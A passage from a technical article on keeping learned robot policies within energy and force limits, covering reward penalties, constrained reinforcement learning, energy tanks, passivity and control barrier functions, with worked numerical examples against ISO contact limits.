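More recent work combines effort penalties with other ways of saving energy. Choi and colleagues kept an effort penalty in the reward throughout training. Early on, they also tilted gravity as if the simulated humanoid were walking downhill, then gradually removed the tilt. Combined with a temporary penalty on positive power, this reduced mechanical energy per distance by 6.8% at 0.5 m/s and 15.2% at 2.0 m/s, averaged over five training runs. At 1.0 m/s, the full method saved 9.7%, and a version without the tilt saved 5.9%. On the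 real robot, the saving for forward walking was 4.5%, within the variation between trials, but it reached 16.3% when training also rewarded human-like motion.

*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) best illustrates the drawback of saving power through a penalty. Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues trained policies for a small four-legged robot with different weights on a power penalty, then ran each in simulation for five seconds at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s.

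| Penalty weight | Average power (W) | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 1 cut power by 23% and increased the speed error only slightly, from 5.3% to 6.1% of the commanded speed. (The paper reports these errors as 7.9% and 9.2%, which are percentages of 1 m/s.) Between weights of 1 and 4, each watt saved added almost five times as much speed error as it did between 0 and 1.

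The penalty in this experiment covers friction and heat in the motors. It leaves out the mechanical work that moves the legs, which is the energy a leg could transfer to a person it hits. Heat depends on the square of the torque, so under the paper's motor model a joint that holds 3 newton-metres (N·m) without moving loses about 1.9 W. A policy can therefore improve its score by standing on straighter legs, which need less torque, and the body height rose by about 2 cm as the penalty's weight went from 0 to 10. Standing straighter saves battery charge but doesn't make a swinging leg less dangerous.

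### A penalty is an exchange rate

A penalty weight determines how much reward a robot loses for each unit of effort. In an early example, *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gave a four-legged robot 1 point for each metre it moved forward and subtracted 0.008 points for each joule its motors used. The penalty for one joule therefore cancelled the reward for 8 mm of progress, and any movement that gained more than 8 mm per joule raised the score.

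A fixed penalty per joule works well for continual effort but badly for rare, violent events. Suppose a policy causes a 50 J impact once in 1,000 episodes. That is roughly the energy of a 5 kg weight after a one-metre fall, and about 1,800 times the limit for a clamped face. Averaged over all the episodes, it adds only 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 J per episode. Even if the reward counted all of the impact energy, the penalty under Tan and colleagues' weight would cancel out only 0.4 mm of progress per episode. Training would therefore favour a riskier way of moving that gained one millimetre per episode.

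Raising the weight a thousandfold would increase the expected penalty for the rare impact to 40 cm per episode. It would also add a penalty of 8 m for every ordinary joule, so the robot would score best by standing still. A separate term that applies only above a threshold avoids that problem because it doesn't penalise ordinary movement. But the penalty for a violation is still finite, so the expected penalty remains small when violations are rare.

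Some reward formulas weaken the price further. Liang and colleagues use

exp(−P / (1000·v + 500·ω))

where P is the absolute power summed over the joints, v the robot's forward speed and ω its turning speed. This term always lies between 0 and 1, which makes training more stable. It also means that with their recommended weight of 1, a burst of power lasting one control step can cost at most one point, however large the burst is. The formula divides by speed as well, so 100 W at 1 m/s and 200 W at 2 m/s get the same score. That is sensible for a robot that has to cover ground efficiently, but at 2 m/s a limb carries four times the kinetic energy it has at 1 m/s. Near people, this term would give no reason to slow down.

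### Signs of a bad weight

If the penalty's weight is too low, the policy moves in wasteful ways that still earn the task reward. Liang and colleagues' robot bounced on all four legs at every speed when the weight was 0. Too high a weight makes the robot stop doing the task. With a weight of 1.5, the same robot stopped moving when told to go faster than 1.9 m/s. Liang and colleagues say the results aren't very sensitive to the weight, since a weight of 1 worked in all their experiments. But a weight of 0.5 saved little energy, so the useful range seems to have been fairly narrow.

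A robot that stands still early in training may start walking later. Fu and colleagues' policy first learned to stand, which uses little energy, and then to walk. Aractingi and colleagues, however, saw policies get stuck standing still, because doing so keeps several penalties low at once. They solved this by multiplying all the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1, so that the robot learned to follow commands before effort mattered much. Without the gradual increase, training was slower and ended with a lower reward.

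Combining effort into one physical quantity can also make tuning easier. Aractingi and colleagues trained policies with three separate penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration. These policies used 15.5 W with a speed error of 0.122 m/s. Policies trained with the single power penalty at a weight of 2 used 12.0 W with about the same error.

Sometimes no weight on the energy penalty works. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1 on a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid. Low weights didn't reduce the robot's energy use, and high ones made it fall over.

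No formula converts an impact limit such as 0.028 J into a penalty weight, because the weight's effect depends on the other reward terms, the robot and the task. An engineer has to train a policy, measure its impacts, change the weight and train again.

### From a price to a limit

A training constraint lets the engineer state the limit directly. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that constraints suit engineers better because they have physical units and often carry over to other robots. Joint limits, for example, can come straight from the file that describes the robot's body. They trained walking policies for six four-legged robots and a two-legged one with more than ten constraints and only three reward terms, and had to adjust just one reward weight.

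The usual mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the simulator returns a reward and, separately, one or more costs. If J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ b

where b is the limit the engineer sets. Both totals are averages over many episodes, and algorithms often count later steps for less.

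Lagrangian methods solve this by adjusting a price during training. They maximise

J_R − λ·(J_C − b)

where λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of a unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + β·(J_C − b))

Here β sets how fast the price changes. Suppose the limit is 60 J, the robot uses 100 J and β is 0.001. The price then rises by 0.04 per round and keeps rising until energy use falls to the limit. If the robot uses less than 60 J, the price falls, possibly to zero. (The version of this rule that Huang and colleagues print has the sign reversed, which would make energy cheaper whenever the robot used too much. Their description of the training has it the right way round.)

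So the method still uses an exchange rate, but the algorithm finds it. Huang and colleagues' humanoid learned to walk within a limit of 60 J per 24 seconds, an average of 2.5 W. Over ten runs of ten seconds, the real robot used 1.7 W. At almost the same speed, the best policy they could train with an ordinary penalty used 3.9 W, and a conventional controller used 9.1 W. The knee torques also suggest that the robot stepped more lightly with the new method.

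Constrained policy optimization, a 2017 method, is another way to enforce the limit. It makes only small changes to the policy in each round. Within that range, it uses linear approximations of reward and cost to pick the change that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. Kim and colleagues consider it effective but cumbersome, because it needs second derivatives. Their own method adds a term that becomes very steep as cost approaches the limit. They describe Lagrangian training as often unstable and sensitive to its settings. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, however, it led to about 60 J with each of three values of β spanning a factor of 100.

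In the humanoid experiment, what the energy limit covers matters more for protecting people than the choice of algorithm. A limit of 60 J in total over 24 seconds would still permit 50 J in a single movement if the rest of the walk needed only 10 J. To limit impacts, the cost has to be something like the peak energy or the amount by which each contact exceeds its limit.

Huang and colleagues tried energy limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J and chose 60 J because it gave the best balance between saving energy and walking steadily. They therefore based the limit on the robot's abilities. A limit based on what a person can tolerate might be one that the algorithm can't meet while still learning the task. When they added constraints on foot clearance, foot speed at contact and collisions between the robot's own body parts, the robot fell sooner, and none of the three algorithms they compared met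 the self-collision limit.

### Ending the episode on a violation

Another way to enforce a limit is to end the episode when the robot exceeds it. The robot then loses all the reward it could still have earned, which is usually a lot. Zhang and colleagues did this with the energy limit mentioned in the first section.

Ending the episode whenever the robot violates a constraint can prevent learning altogether. In *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), a four-legged robot trained under this rule with more than 60 constraints earned no reward. An untrained robot is always violating some constraint, so the algorithm probably had no successful behaviour to reinforce.

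Chane-Sane and colleagues instead make termination probabilistic. For each constraint, they divide the size of the violation by a running average of the worst recent violations, cap the result at 1 and multiply it by a maximum probability. The termination probability δ is the largest of these values. The simulation continues, but the algorithm multiplies the current and all later rewards by 1 − δ.

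Suppose the torque limit is 3 N·m, the worst recent violations exceed it by 2 N·m on average, and the maximum probability is 0.25. A torque of 4 N·m exceeds the limit by 1 N·m, half that average, so δ is 0.125 and the robot keeps 87.5% of the reward from then on. A small violation reduces the reward less than a large one, so the policy can learn to recover. Because δ is capped at 0.25, a violation far worse than any recent one reduces the reward no more than one that matches the recent worst.

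The maximum probability was 1 for foot contact forces and for knee or body collisions. For most other constraints, including torque, it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. *SoloParkour* (2024) later used the same division into hard and soft constraints to train a robot that climbs obstacles using vision.

In simulation on flat ground, the trained policies exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a competing constrained method, and earned more reward. On the real robot, over an obstacle course with stairs, a slope and a high platform, they exceeded the limit 0.5% of the time and succeeded in 79% of attempts. A second version, which also treated the commanded speed as a constraint, succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. The two versions differed most when the robot had to climb stairs sideways, which the first version often did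 not attempt. There was therefore still a trade-off between success and violations, even though nobody had set a penalty weight.

Exceeding the torque limit half a percent of the time amounts to 0.3 seconds in every minute, which is a good result for a robot whose motors can survive an occasional overload. But a clamp in the controller would have prevented these violations. Constraints in training are more useful for quantities that a controller can't clamp directly, such as the force of an impact, though Chane-Sane and colleagues report violation rates only for torque.

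### When the cost is itself a prediction

The simulator computes energy and torque costs exactly, at least for the simulated robot. Costs are harder to compute when a robot has to follow spoken or written instructions in a cluttered room. Such robots increasingly use vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and an instruction to actions. Developers usually train these models by imitation, without a reward or cost. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that collecting reward signals from real robots is expensive and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences.

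The SafeVLA method trains these models with constrained reinforcement learning. Later papers have tried to improve on it, partly by using learned models to predict constraint violations. The video model in *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts what the camera will see if the robot takes a given action, and estimates the risk of collision from its internal representation of the scene. The policy can then train on predicted outcomes instead of real ones.

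According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), Lagrangian training on expected cost often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method uses a vision-language model to score the safety of camera images against a written rubric, so nobody has to label each moment by hand. The scores are used to train a safety critic, a network that estimates whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state from its current state. Training maximises reward where the critic predicts that the robot can, but ignores reward and concentrates on recovery near unsafe states. Compared with SafeVLA, this reduced total safety cost by 57% on average over five benchmarks and raised the success rate by 0.13.

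With methods like this, errors in the cost model become errors in the safeguard. Suppose the model recognises only half of all dangerous contacts, and training reduces the recognised ones to 5 per 1,000 episodes. If the model misses contacts at random, the real rate is 10 per 1,000. The real rate may be higher in practice, because training favours movements that the model fails to recognise as dangerous. Agarwal and colleagues took the absolute value of power because of the same problem, but in their case the errors were in the simulator rather than in a network.

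Camera images are also a poor way to judge force. A gripper resting on someone's wrist can look the same whether it presses with 5 N or 150 N. A vision-language model may detect a knife pointing at a person, which no energy term would, but the engineer needs measured or simulated force to tell how hard the gripper is pressing.

Predicting costs is difficult even in simulation. Huang and colleagues calculated energy cost directly from recorded episodes and met their energy limit. For self-collision they trained a critic to predict the cost, and that limit was the one every algorithm failed to meet. They suspect that the critic couldn't infer the positions of the robot's body parts from joint angles. Differences in the size of the costs may also have contributed.

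### What convergence would guarantee

Suppose that constrained training worked perfectly and found a policy whose expected cost was exactly within the limit. The result would hold only on average over the simulated episodes, but it would still restrict how often large costs could occur. If cost can't be negative and averages at most b, then the probability of a cost of at least a is at most b/a. (This is Markov's inequality.)

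With an average limit of 0.05 J per episode, a 50 J impact could therefore occur in at most one in 1,000 episodes (0.05 / 50). For a robot that completes one episode a minute through an eight-hour shift, that allows about one such impact every two shifts. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require an average limit of 0.00005 J. The algorithm would have to estimate this tiny average from samples that are almost all zero, and a million episodes might not include a single impact.

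A cost that counts violations makes the guarantee easier to interpret. If the cost is 1 for any episode in which a contact exceeds its limit and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of a violation, and the engineer can set it directly. But the cost is the same for a contact slightly over the limit and one at 50 J.

Real training only approximates the ideal solution. The algorithm estimates costs from a finite number of episodes, λ may still be changing when training stops, and there may be no policy that satisfies all the constraints. *VLSA* (2025) makes a more basic objection: SafeVLA's training improves safety but includes nothing that enforces a boundary while the robot runs. The same is true of every method in this section.

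A policy that meets a constraint in training can violate it after even a modest change of setting. Huang and colleagues set a limit of 3.3 W for walking at 0.2 m/s. Their policy used 2.8 W in the simulator where it was trained, but 3.5 W in a second simulator with the same robot and commanded speed.

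## Putting an energy tank between policy and motors

An energy tank puts the limit in the controller, so it still applies after training ends. The tank is a number in the controller's memory that records how much work, in joules, the motors may still do. The engineer sets the starting value, and the controller subtracts energy as the motors use it. When the number reaches zero, the controller stops passing on the policy's commands. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to a 2006 paper on remote-controlled robots. Engineers use tanks to make a controller passive whatever commands it produces.

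### The robot's power balance

A robot's mechanical energy E is the kinetic energy of its moving parts plus its potential energy, which comes mostly from height. It changes at the rate

dE/dt = τ·q̇ + F·ẋ − friction losses

Here τ stands for the motor torques, q̇ for the joint speeds, F for the force a person or object exerts on the hand, and ẋ for the hand's velocity. The first term is the power from the motors and the second is the power from this external force.

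With the motors off, the robot is passive, because E can rise only by the energy that comes in from outside. With the motors on it may not be, since they can keep drawing power from the mains. A tank gives them a finite supply. If T is the energy left in the tank and all the motors' work comes out of it, the motor term cancels from the sum of E and T:

d(E + T)/dt = F·ẋ − friction losses ≤ F·ẋ

This is useful because nobody can model everything a robot might touch. Suppose the hand bumps into a door on a spring. The door has no energy source, so it is passive too. Any energy the robot gains through the contact comes from the door, and their combined energy can't rise above its starting value. The hand and the door may swing back and forth, but the swings can't keep growing. Zanella and colleagues (2023) call this contact stability. The argument doesn't depend on the door's mass or stiffness,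 so it also applies to a table, a cushion or an object that was not in the training data.

The reverse also holds for a broad class of systems. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, prove that a robot in this class must be passive to remain stable in contact with every passive environment. Colgate and Hogan had proved a version for simple linear systems in 1988. So for any such robot that isn't passive, some passive object would make it unstable. On these grounds, Stramigioli (2015), in *Energy-Aware Robotics*, argued that robots must be passive when in contact with unknown environments.

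People aren't passive, because their muscles supply energy. Zanella and colleagues say that contact with an active environment is still stable if the robot dissipates at least as much energy as the environment generates. Whether it does depends on the person as well as the robot, so the guarantee is weaker for people than for passive objects such as furniture.

### Charging the tank step by step

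The tank of Zanella and colleagues works in discrete time steps. In each step the motors apply a constant torque w while the joints turn from q to q_next. The work they do is torque times angle, added up over the joints:

w·(q_next − q)

If the result is positive, the controller subtracts it from the tank. If it is negative, the motors were braking, and the controller leaves the tank unchanged, which is called the no-refill rule. Before each step, the controller also checks whether the tank has fallen to a small threshold. If it has, the controller replaces the policy's command with zero torque.

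The table follows a single frictionless joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m². The tank starts at 0.42 J and the threshold is 0.05 J. Each step lasts 0.1 s, far longer than in a real control loop, to keep the numbers simple.

| Step | What happens | Torque commanded (N·m) | Torque applied (N·m) | Rotation (rad) | Motor work (J) | Left in tank (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint speeds up | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
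| 2 | Joint speeds up | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Joint brakes | −1 | −1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Obstacle blocks the joint | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 5 | Obstacle moves away | 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 6 | Tank is below the threshold | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 |

In step 6 the joint is still turning with 0.2 J of kinetic energy, which the cut-off doesn't remove.

Passivity follows from adding up the energy changes in each step. The robot's energy changes by the motors' work plus the work from outside, minus the energy lost to friction. The tank's energy falls by the motors' work if that work is positive and otherwise stays the same, so it always falls by at least the motors' work. The total energy of the robot and tank can therefore rise by no more than the work from outside. The proof assumes nothing about the policy, so the result holds for any command.

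The calculation of motor work is exact for a step of any length if the torque stays constant and the sensor measures the angle at the motor. But the controller can calculate the work only after the step ends, so the last step can use more energy than the tank holds. Suppose the braking in step 3 had refilled the tank. The tank would then hold 0.17 J before step 6, the check would allow the command, and the joint would turn 0.3 rad at 2 N·m, using 0.6 J. In a loop running 1,000 times a second, the same torque at the start of step 6 would use only about 0.004 J per step, so the tank belongs in the fast loop. The scaling layer in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* reduces the risk of using more energy than is available by estimating each step's energy in advance from the current speed. Unlike the tank of Zanella and colleagues, it deducts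 energy for braking as well as driving.

On real hardware, passivity holds only approximately. *Safety and Guaranteed Stability Through Embedded Energy-Aware Actuators* warns that delays in computing and communication readily destroy it, and proposes measuring the energy inside the actuators themselves. Sensor noise also affects it. In *Passive Variable Impedance for Shared Control*, Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on a real arm that rotated and then hit a hard surface. Over ten runs, an average of about 0.016 J entered the system in violation of passivity, compared with 1.75 J without the method. The result is good for stability, but 0.016 J is more than half of the 0.028 J that ISO's method allows for a clamped face.

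Changing the tank's formula can't remove the need for a cut-off. In the original continuous-time version, the controller divides by a quantity that reaches zero when the tank is empty. Some designs use an exponential formula that never reaches zero. Califano and colleagues test this on a 1 kg mass that a constant force of 1 N accelerates from rest, with 1 J in the tank. The energy runs out after 1.4 s under either formula, and with the exponential one, the tank's internal variable goes to minus infinity at that moment.

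### Choosing the starting level

Passivity holds for any finite starting level, so the proof can't be used to choose one. Zanella and colleagues use the task energy, the smallest starting level that lasts until the task is done. To estimate it, the engineer runs the trained policy many times with the cut-off disabled, adds up the energy used in each episode and takes the highest total. The tank then starts slightly above that total.

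If the tank runs out, the robot has used more energy than in any of the trial episodes. Zanella and colleagues therefore treat depletion as a sign that the robot is not executing the task as expected, perhaps because something is pushing the arm or the payload is too heavy. This is useful because a learned policy usually gives no reliable warning when a scene is unfamiliar.

However, the signal comes late. If a task normally takes 5 J and the arm goes wrong after using 1 J, it must use at least another 4 J before the controller reacts. Faults that use little energy may never trigger a reaction.

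The tank will also cause false alarms. Suppose an engineer measures 100 ordinary episodes and sets the tank's starting energy to the highest total used. The next ordinary episode has about a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding it, because each of the 101 episodes is equally likely to use the most energy. A robot that completes one episode a minute would stop about five times in an eight-hour shift even though nothing was wrong. Starting with more energy prevents these stops but gives a faulty policy more energy to use.

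Task energy also depends on the policy and on the tank's rules. A policy that wastes energy needs a larger tank for the same task, while a tank that refills during braking can start with less energy. The engineer has to measure task energy again after retraining the policy.

### Two simulated experiments

Zanella and colleagues first added a tank to a pretrained policy they had downloaded, without retraining it. A simulated Panda arm had to turn a door handle and open the door, which was in a different place each time. They set the tank's starting level to the highest energy use in 100 undisturbed episodes. Then they pushed on the arm with a force chosen to empty the tank.

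The policy used energy without limit as it worked against the force, but its average energy use levelled off when the tank was added. The experiment shows that an engineer can add the limit to a finished policy, which matters for large models that few users can retrain. It doesn't show how well depletion detects ordinary faults, because the researchers chose the force to drain the tank. They also measured energy rather than contact force, and an outside force can still accelerate the arm after the motors have cut out.

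In the second experiment, they trained policies with the tank in place, again using the motorised rod from the first section. They first trained policies without a tank, measured their task energy, and used that as the tank's starting level when training new policies. An episode ended when the tank ran out, which discouraged policies from draining it only because the reward was always positive. With negative rewards, a policy might have learned to empty the tank to end the episode sooner.

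During training, the policies without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy as those with one. The policies with a tank took longer to learn but reached the same final reward and position error. Once trained, they also moved more smoothly and had a lower task energy.

The factor of 50 mainly reflects how much energy unrestricted exploration can waste, because the tank limited the other policies' energy use by design. The difference would matter most when training on a real robot, where early exploration can break things. But in this experiment, the researchers had to train a policy without a tank before they could choose the tank's size. Someone training on hardware would first need to estimate the size in a simulator or make a cautious guess.

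### The energy that lifts a payload can also hit a face

Lifting a 1 kg object by 0.5 m takes 1 × 9.81 × 0.5 = 4.9 J. If the policy's commands have to supply that energy, the tank must start with at least 4.9 J. All of that energy is available from the first step, and in an unfamiliar scene the policy might use it to swing the arm sideways.

If the motors released 4.9 J at once into an effective mass of 5.5 kg, the hand would reach √(2 × 4.9 / 5.5) = 1.3 m/s, above the 0.15 m/s limit for the face. At 1.3 m/s, ISO's model predicts a force of about 570 N on a head that is free to recoil, against a limit of 65 N. A tank that held only the 0.064 J of kinetic energy permitted at 0.15 m/s would supply only enough energy to lift the object 6.5 mm.

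Other manipulation tasks can take even more energy. *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2026) predicts the mechanical work of robot actions in 12 simulated tasks. Its absolute and percentage prediction errors imply an average of about 11 J per action for pushing buttons and 61 J for turning a tap. Even 11 J is enough to accelerate the 5.5 kg hand from rest to 2 m/s.

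Gravity compensation can reduce the energy the tank needs. Many controllers calculate the torque that holds up the arm and its load, and add it to the policy's command. If the energy for that torque doesn't come from the tank, the tank has to cover only acceleration, friction and work on objects. But the controller needs the correct payload. The manual from Mecademic, a maker of small industrial arms, gives a default payload of 0 kg, so the user has to enter the real figure. Compensation also adds energy from outside the tank. If the arm drops a 1 kg object and the controller keeps compensating for it, the motors push the hand upward with a force of 9.8 N, which adds 4.9 J over half a metre without drawing on the tank.

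Even a 1 J tank caused problems on real hardware. Mühlbauer and colleagues tested one that controlled how quickly an arm's virtual spring could stiffen. When they switched the spring on, the tank had enough energy for full stiffness at once, and the arm moved suddenly. Later, someone pulled on the arm and the tank ran out, so the controller rapidly switched the spring on and off. A larger tank would have reduced this chattering, but they had chosen a small one to limit sudden movements. They calculate that 1 J could accelerate their arm, with an estimated 5 kg at the hand, to more than 0.6 m/s.

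The tank must therefore hold enough energy for the task but too little to hurt anyone. If the task needs more energy than is safe, no starting level meets both requirements. Zanella and colleagues write in their 2026 review that an oversized tank has no effect on commands until it runs out, which reduces it to "a trick to formally prove passivity". One remedy is to limit power as well, with what engineers call a valve, so that the 4.9 J can leave the tank only slowly.

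### What refilling changes

Under the no-refill rule, the tank's starting level is a budget for all the work the motors do during the task. If braking returns energy to the tank, the starting level can act as a limit on kinetic energy instead. With refilling, perfect gravity compensation and no friction, energy only moves between the tank and the arm, so an arm that starts at rest can't have more kinetic energy than the starting level unless something outside pushes it. With 0.028 J in the tank, a 5.5 kg hand could then keep moving at up to 0.10 m/s indefinitely, whereas under the no-refill rule, accelerating to that speed once would use up the tank.

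*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) uses a refillable tank to keep an arm's free movement within ISO's energy limit. If the desired force would take too much energy, the controller calculates the closest force that the tank has enough energy for. On a real arm, friction and work on objects gradually drain such a tank, and a person who pushes the arm adds energy that didn't come from the tank. The method therefore also has to track energy that enters and leaves through contact.

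Some tanks recover energy lost to damping. In *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects*, Brunner, Giacomini and colleagues (2022) describe a flying robot whose tank gains a set share of the dissipated energy and loses whatever the active commands use. The robot stays passive because the recovered energy has already left its motion. But someone who pushes a heavily damped arm with 10 N over half a metre does 5 J of work, and if the tank recovers all of it, the policy has another 5 J to use later.

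Energy can also accumulate while the arm is blocked. Mühlbauer and colleagues found that a lot of energy entered their system during a run in which the arm pressed against a hard surface. They warn that a tank storing this energy could later cause violent, unexpected motion. According to Califano and colleagues, the usual precaution is to set a maximum level for the tank and discard any excess.

The tank needs regular refills during repetitive work. A robot that lifts the 1 kg object once a minute uses about 2,400 J in an eight-hour shift, and a tank that started with that much energy would be useless as a safeguard. A separate supervisor program can instead reset the tank to 4.9 J or slightly more before each lift. The policy shouldn't control the resets, because if it wrongly started a new lift every second, it could draw 4.9 J every second. Califano and colleagues note that the system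 is no longer strictly passive when a supervisor adds energy, and that the rules for adding it have to suit each task.

### Pressing without moving

The tank drains by torque times rotation, so, like the power penalties, it doesn't limit a joint that presses steadily without moving. In step 4 of the example, the joint pushed against an obstacle with 2 N·m and the tank stayed at 0.22 J. The joint could have kept pushing for an hour without draining the tank.

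Pressing on a person takes energy only while the tissue compresses, and very little even then. In ISO's model of the face, the force reaches the 65 N limit after 0.028 J of work and 150 N after 0.15 J. With 4.9 J left, the tank would let the force rise to about 860 N, so the strength of the motors may be the only practical limit.

*Energy budgets for coordinate invariant robot control in physical human–robot interaction* (Lachner, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2021) names collisions and clamping as the two major hazards. A 2022 summary, *Energy-aware robot control in physical human-robot interaction*, explains that limiting kinetic energy is not enough to make clamping safe, because the arm barely moves and the force comes from the controller's virtual spring. The team's controller adjusts itself to limit both the kinetic energy and the energy in this spring.

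Limiting the spring's energy bounds the clamping force, but the bound depends on the stiffness. At the 300 N/m used in the first section, a force of 65 N corresponds to 7 J in the spring. At 3,000 N/m it corresponds to 0.7 J. If an engineer sets a 7 J limit for the soft spring and later makes the spring ten times stiffer, the permitted force rises to more than 200 N. The soft spring is also hazardous, because 7 J could accelerate the 5.5 kg hand to 1.6 m/s if the person pulled free. A separate force limit controls the clamping force more directly.

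### What happens when the tank is empty

Zero torque is unsafe for a raised arm, which falls unless gravity compensation keeps running or brakes engage. A hand that drops freely by 0.5 m reaches about 3 m/s, 20 times the limit for the face, though gear friction slows a real arm. The fall doesn't violate passivity at any speed, because the energy was already stored in the raised arm.

For real robots, Zanella and colleagues suggest braking the joints instead of setting the torque to zero. Brakes hold the arm up, but locked joints can keep someone trapped. If gravity compensation stays on and the other torques drop to zero, the arm floats and a trapped person can push it away, provided the controller has the correct payload value. The best response depends on whether a falling arm or a trapped person is the greater danger at that workstation, and the engineer has to choose it separately from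 the tank's size.

The cut-off can also disable braking. Zanella and colleagues' rule sets every torque to zero once the tank is empty, so a moving arm coasts. Califano and colleagues' version still passes commands that would return energy to the tank, so the motors can slow the arm. An engineer can combine this with the no-refill rule by allowing braking without adding the energy to the tank. Some tanks reduce the commands gradually as the level falls, which avoids the chattering that Mühlbauer and colleagues saw.

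### Why a passive robot can still be unsafe

Stramigioli argued that passivity is a must, but also co-wrote the tank papers that most clearly separate passivity from safety. In their 2023 paper, Zanella and colleagues call the two "distinct concepts". Califano and colleagues reject the common claim that safety requires passivity, saying safety depends on the task, the system and the particular hazard. A tank also can't guarantee that a large amount of stored energy won't leave it quickly.

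Califano and colleagues also raise doubts about the original argument. Passivity guarantees stability with every passive environment, including ones the robot will never meet, and that generality may reduce performance. Walking and other periodic movements need a continual supply of energy, so a purely passive controller can't sustain them. Some designs add a safety rule that breaks passivity, then add a tank to restore it, and they ask why a command that is already safe should need the tank.

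A passive robot can still exceed force limits. In *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026), a VLA proposes how stiff, damped and heavy the arm should feel, and a separate layer checks each proposal using an energy tank and other limits. No passivity violations were recorded in 192 simulated attempts to insert a connector, but nine attempts (4.7%) exceeded the force or torque limits. Cao and colleagues note that passivity constrains energy exchange rather than peak force, and their system monitors force separately.

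Their tank also covers less than the one Zanella and colleagues use. Only increases in the arm's simulated stiffness and mass draw energy from it, so moving the target does not drain it. Mühlbauer and colleagues also treat the energy from a moving target as coming from outside. That makes sense when a person is guiding the robot, but when a learned policy sets the target, the policy becomes an unlimited outside source of energy. The robot can then count as passive even while the policy drives it into someone. Before relying on a claim of passivity, an engineer has to check which energy flows it leaves out.

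Califano and colleagues recommend using tanks to observe energy and power instead of blindly restoring passivity. A tank can track how much energy the policy uses and how fast, and other parts of the controller can act on those figures before the tank is empty.

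## Capping kinetic energy and power at every moment

A controller can limit the robot's kinetic energy at each moment, rather than limiting the motors' total work over a task as a tank without refilling does. Lifting a 1 kg object by half a metre takes 4.9 J, but if the hand and object together have an effective mass of 5.5 kg and rise at 0.1 m/s, they carry only 0.028 J of kinetic energy. A cap near the limit for a clamped face would therefore allow the lift, though at that speed it would take five seconds.

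### The barrier and the smallest correction

Engineers usually enforce such a cap with a control barrier function, a function of the robot's state that is zero or positive in the allowed states and negative elsewhere. The method is not specific to arms: *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) lists applications to cars, quadrotors and walking robots. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, apply it to a robot arm with the function

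h = K_max − K

where K is the arm's total kinetic energy and K_max is the cap. The controller then restricts how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

The engineer chooses the positive number γ. As the arm nears the cap, h shrinks, so its energy has to level off. Friction aside, kinetic energy changes only through the power the arm receives, so this is a condition on torque. With gravity compensation running, it becomes

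τ·q̇ + τ_ext·q̇ ≤ γ·(K_max − K)

where τ is the remaining motor torque, q̇ the joint speeds and τ_ext the joint torques that outside forces cause. With a cap of 1 J and γ = 10 per second, the arm may receive up to 10 W at rest, 2 W when it has 0.8 J, and nothing at 1 J. If a push takes it to 1.2 J, energy has to leave at 2 W or more.

In every cycle, the controller looks for the torque closest to the policy's command that meets this condition:

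minimise |τ − τ_policy|² subject to the condition above

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that a computer can solve within a millisecond at this size. If the policy's torque already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, if no motor is at its limit, the solution is

τ = τ_policy − (excess power / |q̇|²)·q̇

Suppose a single joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² turns at 4 rad/s, so it has 0.8 J of kinetic energy. The policy commands 2 N·m, which would deliver 8 W, but the condition allows only 2 W. The filter divides the 6 W excess by the joint's speed of 4 rad/s to get 1.5 N·m, subtracts this from the commanded torque, and applies the remaining 0.5 N·m.

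The correction always opposes the motion, as a damper would. Califano and colleagues prove that it can only remove energy from the robot, whatever the original command. A passive controller therefore stays passive after filtering, without needing a tank. But a learned policy generally isn't passive, and the filter doesn't make it passive. For example, a policy that scrubs a table can keep supplying energy for hours without ever reaching the cap.

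### What the guarantee assumes

An arm that starts under the cap is mathematically guaranteed to stay under it if the controller meets the condition at every moment and the torque varies smoothly enough with the robot's state. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) works out when a quadratic program ensures this smoothness. On a real robot, the guarantee depends on several further assumptions.

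The inertia model has to be correct, because the controller calculates K from it. If the effective mass at the hand is 3 kg and someone forgets to enter a 1 kg payload, the hand's real energy is a third higher than the calculated value.

The motors must also be able to deliver the corrected torque. A joint that turns at 2 rad/s and can brake with at most 5 N·m can remove energy at no more than 10 W. If a person adds energy faster than that, no available torque meets the condition.

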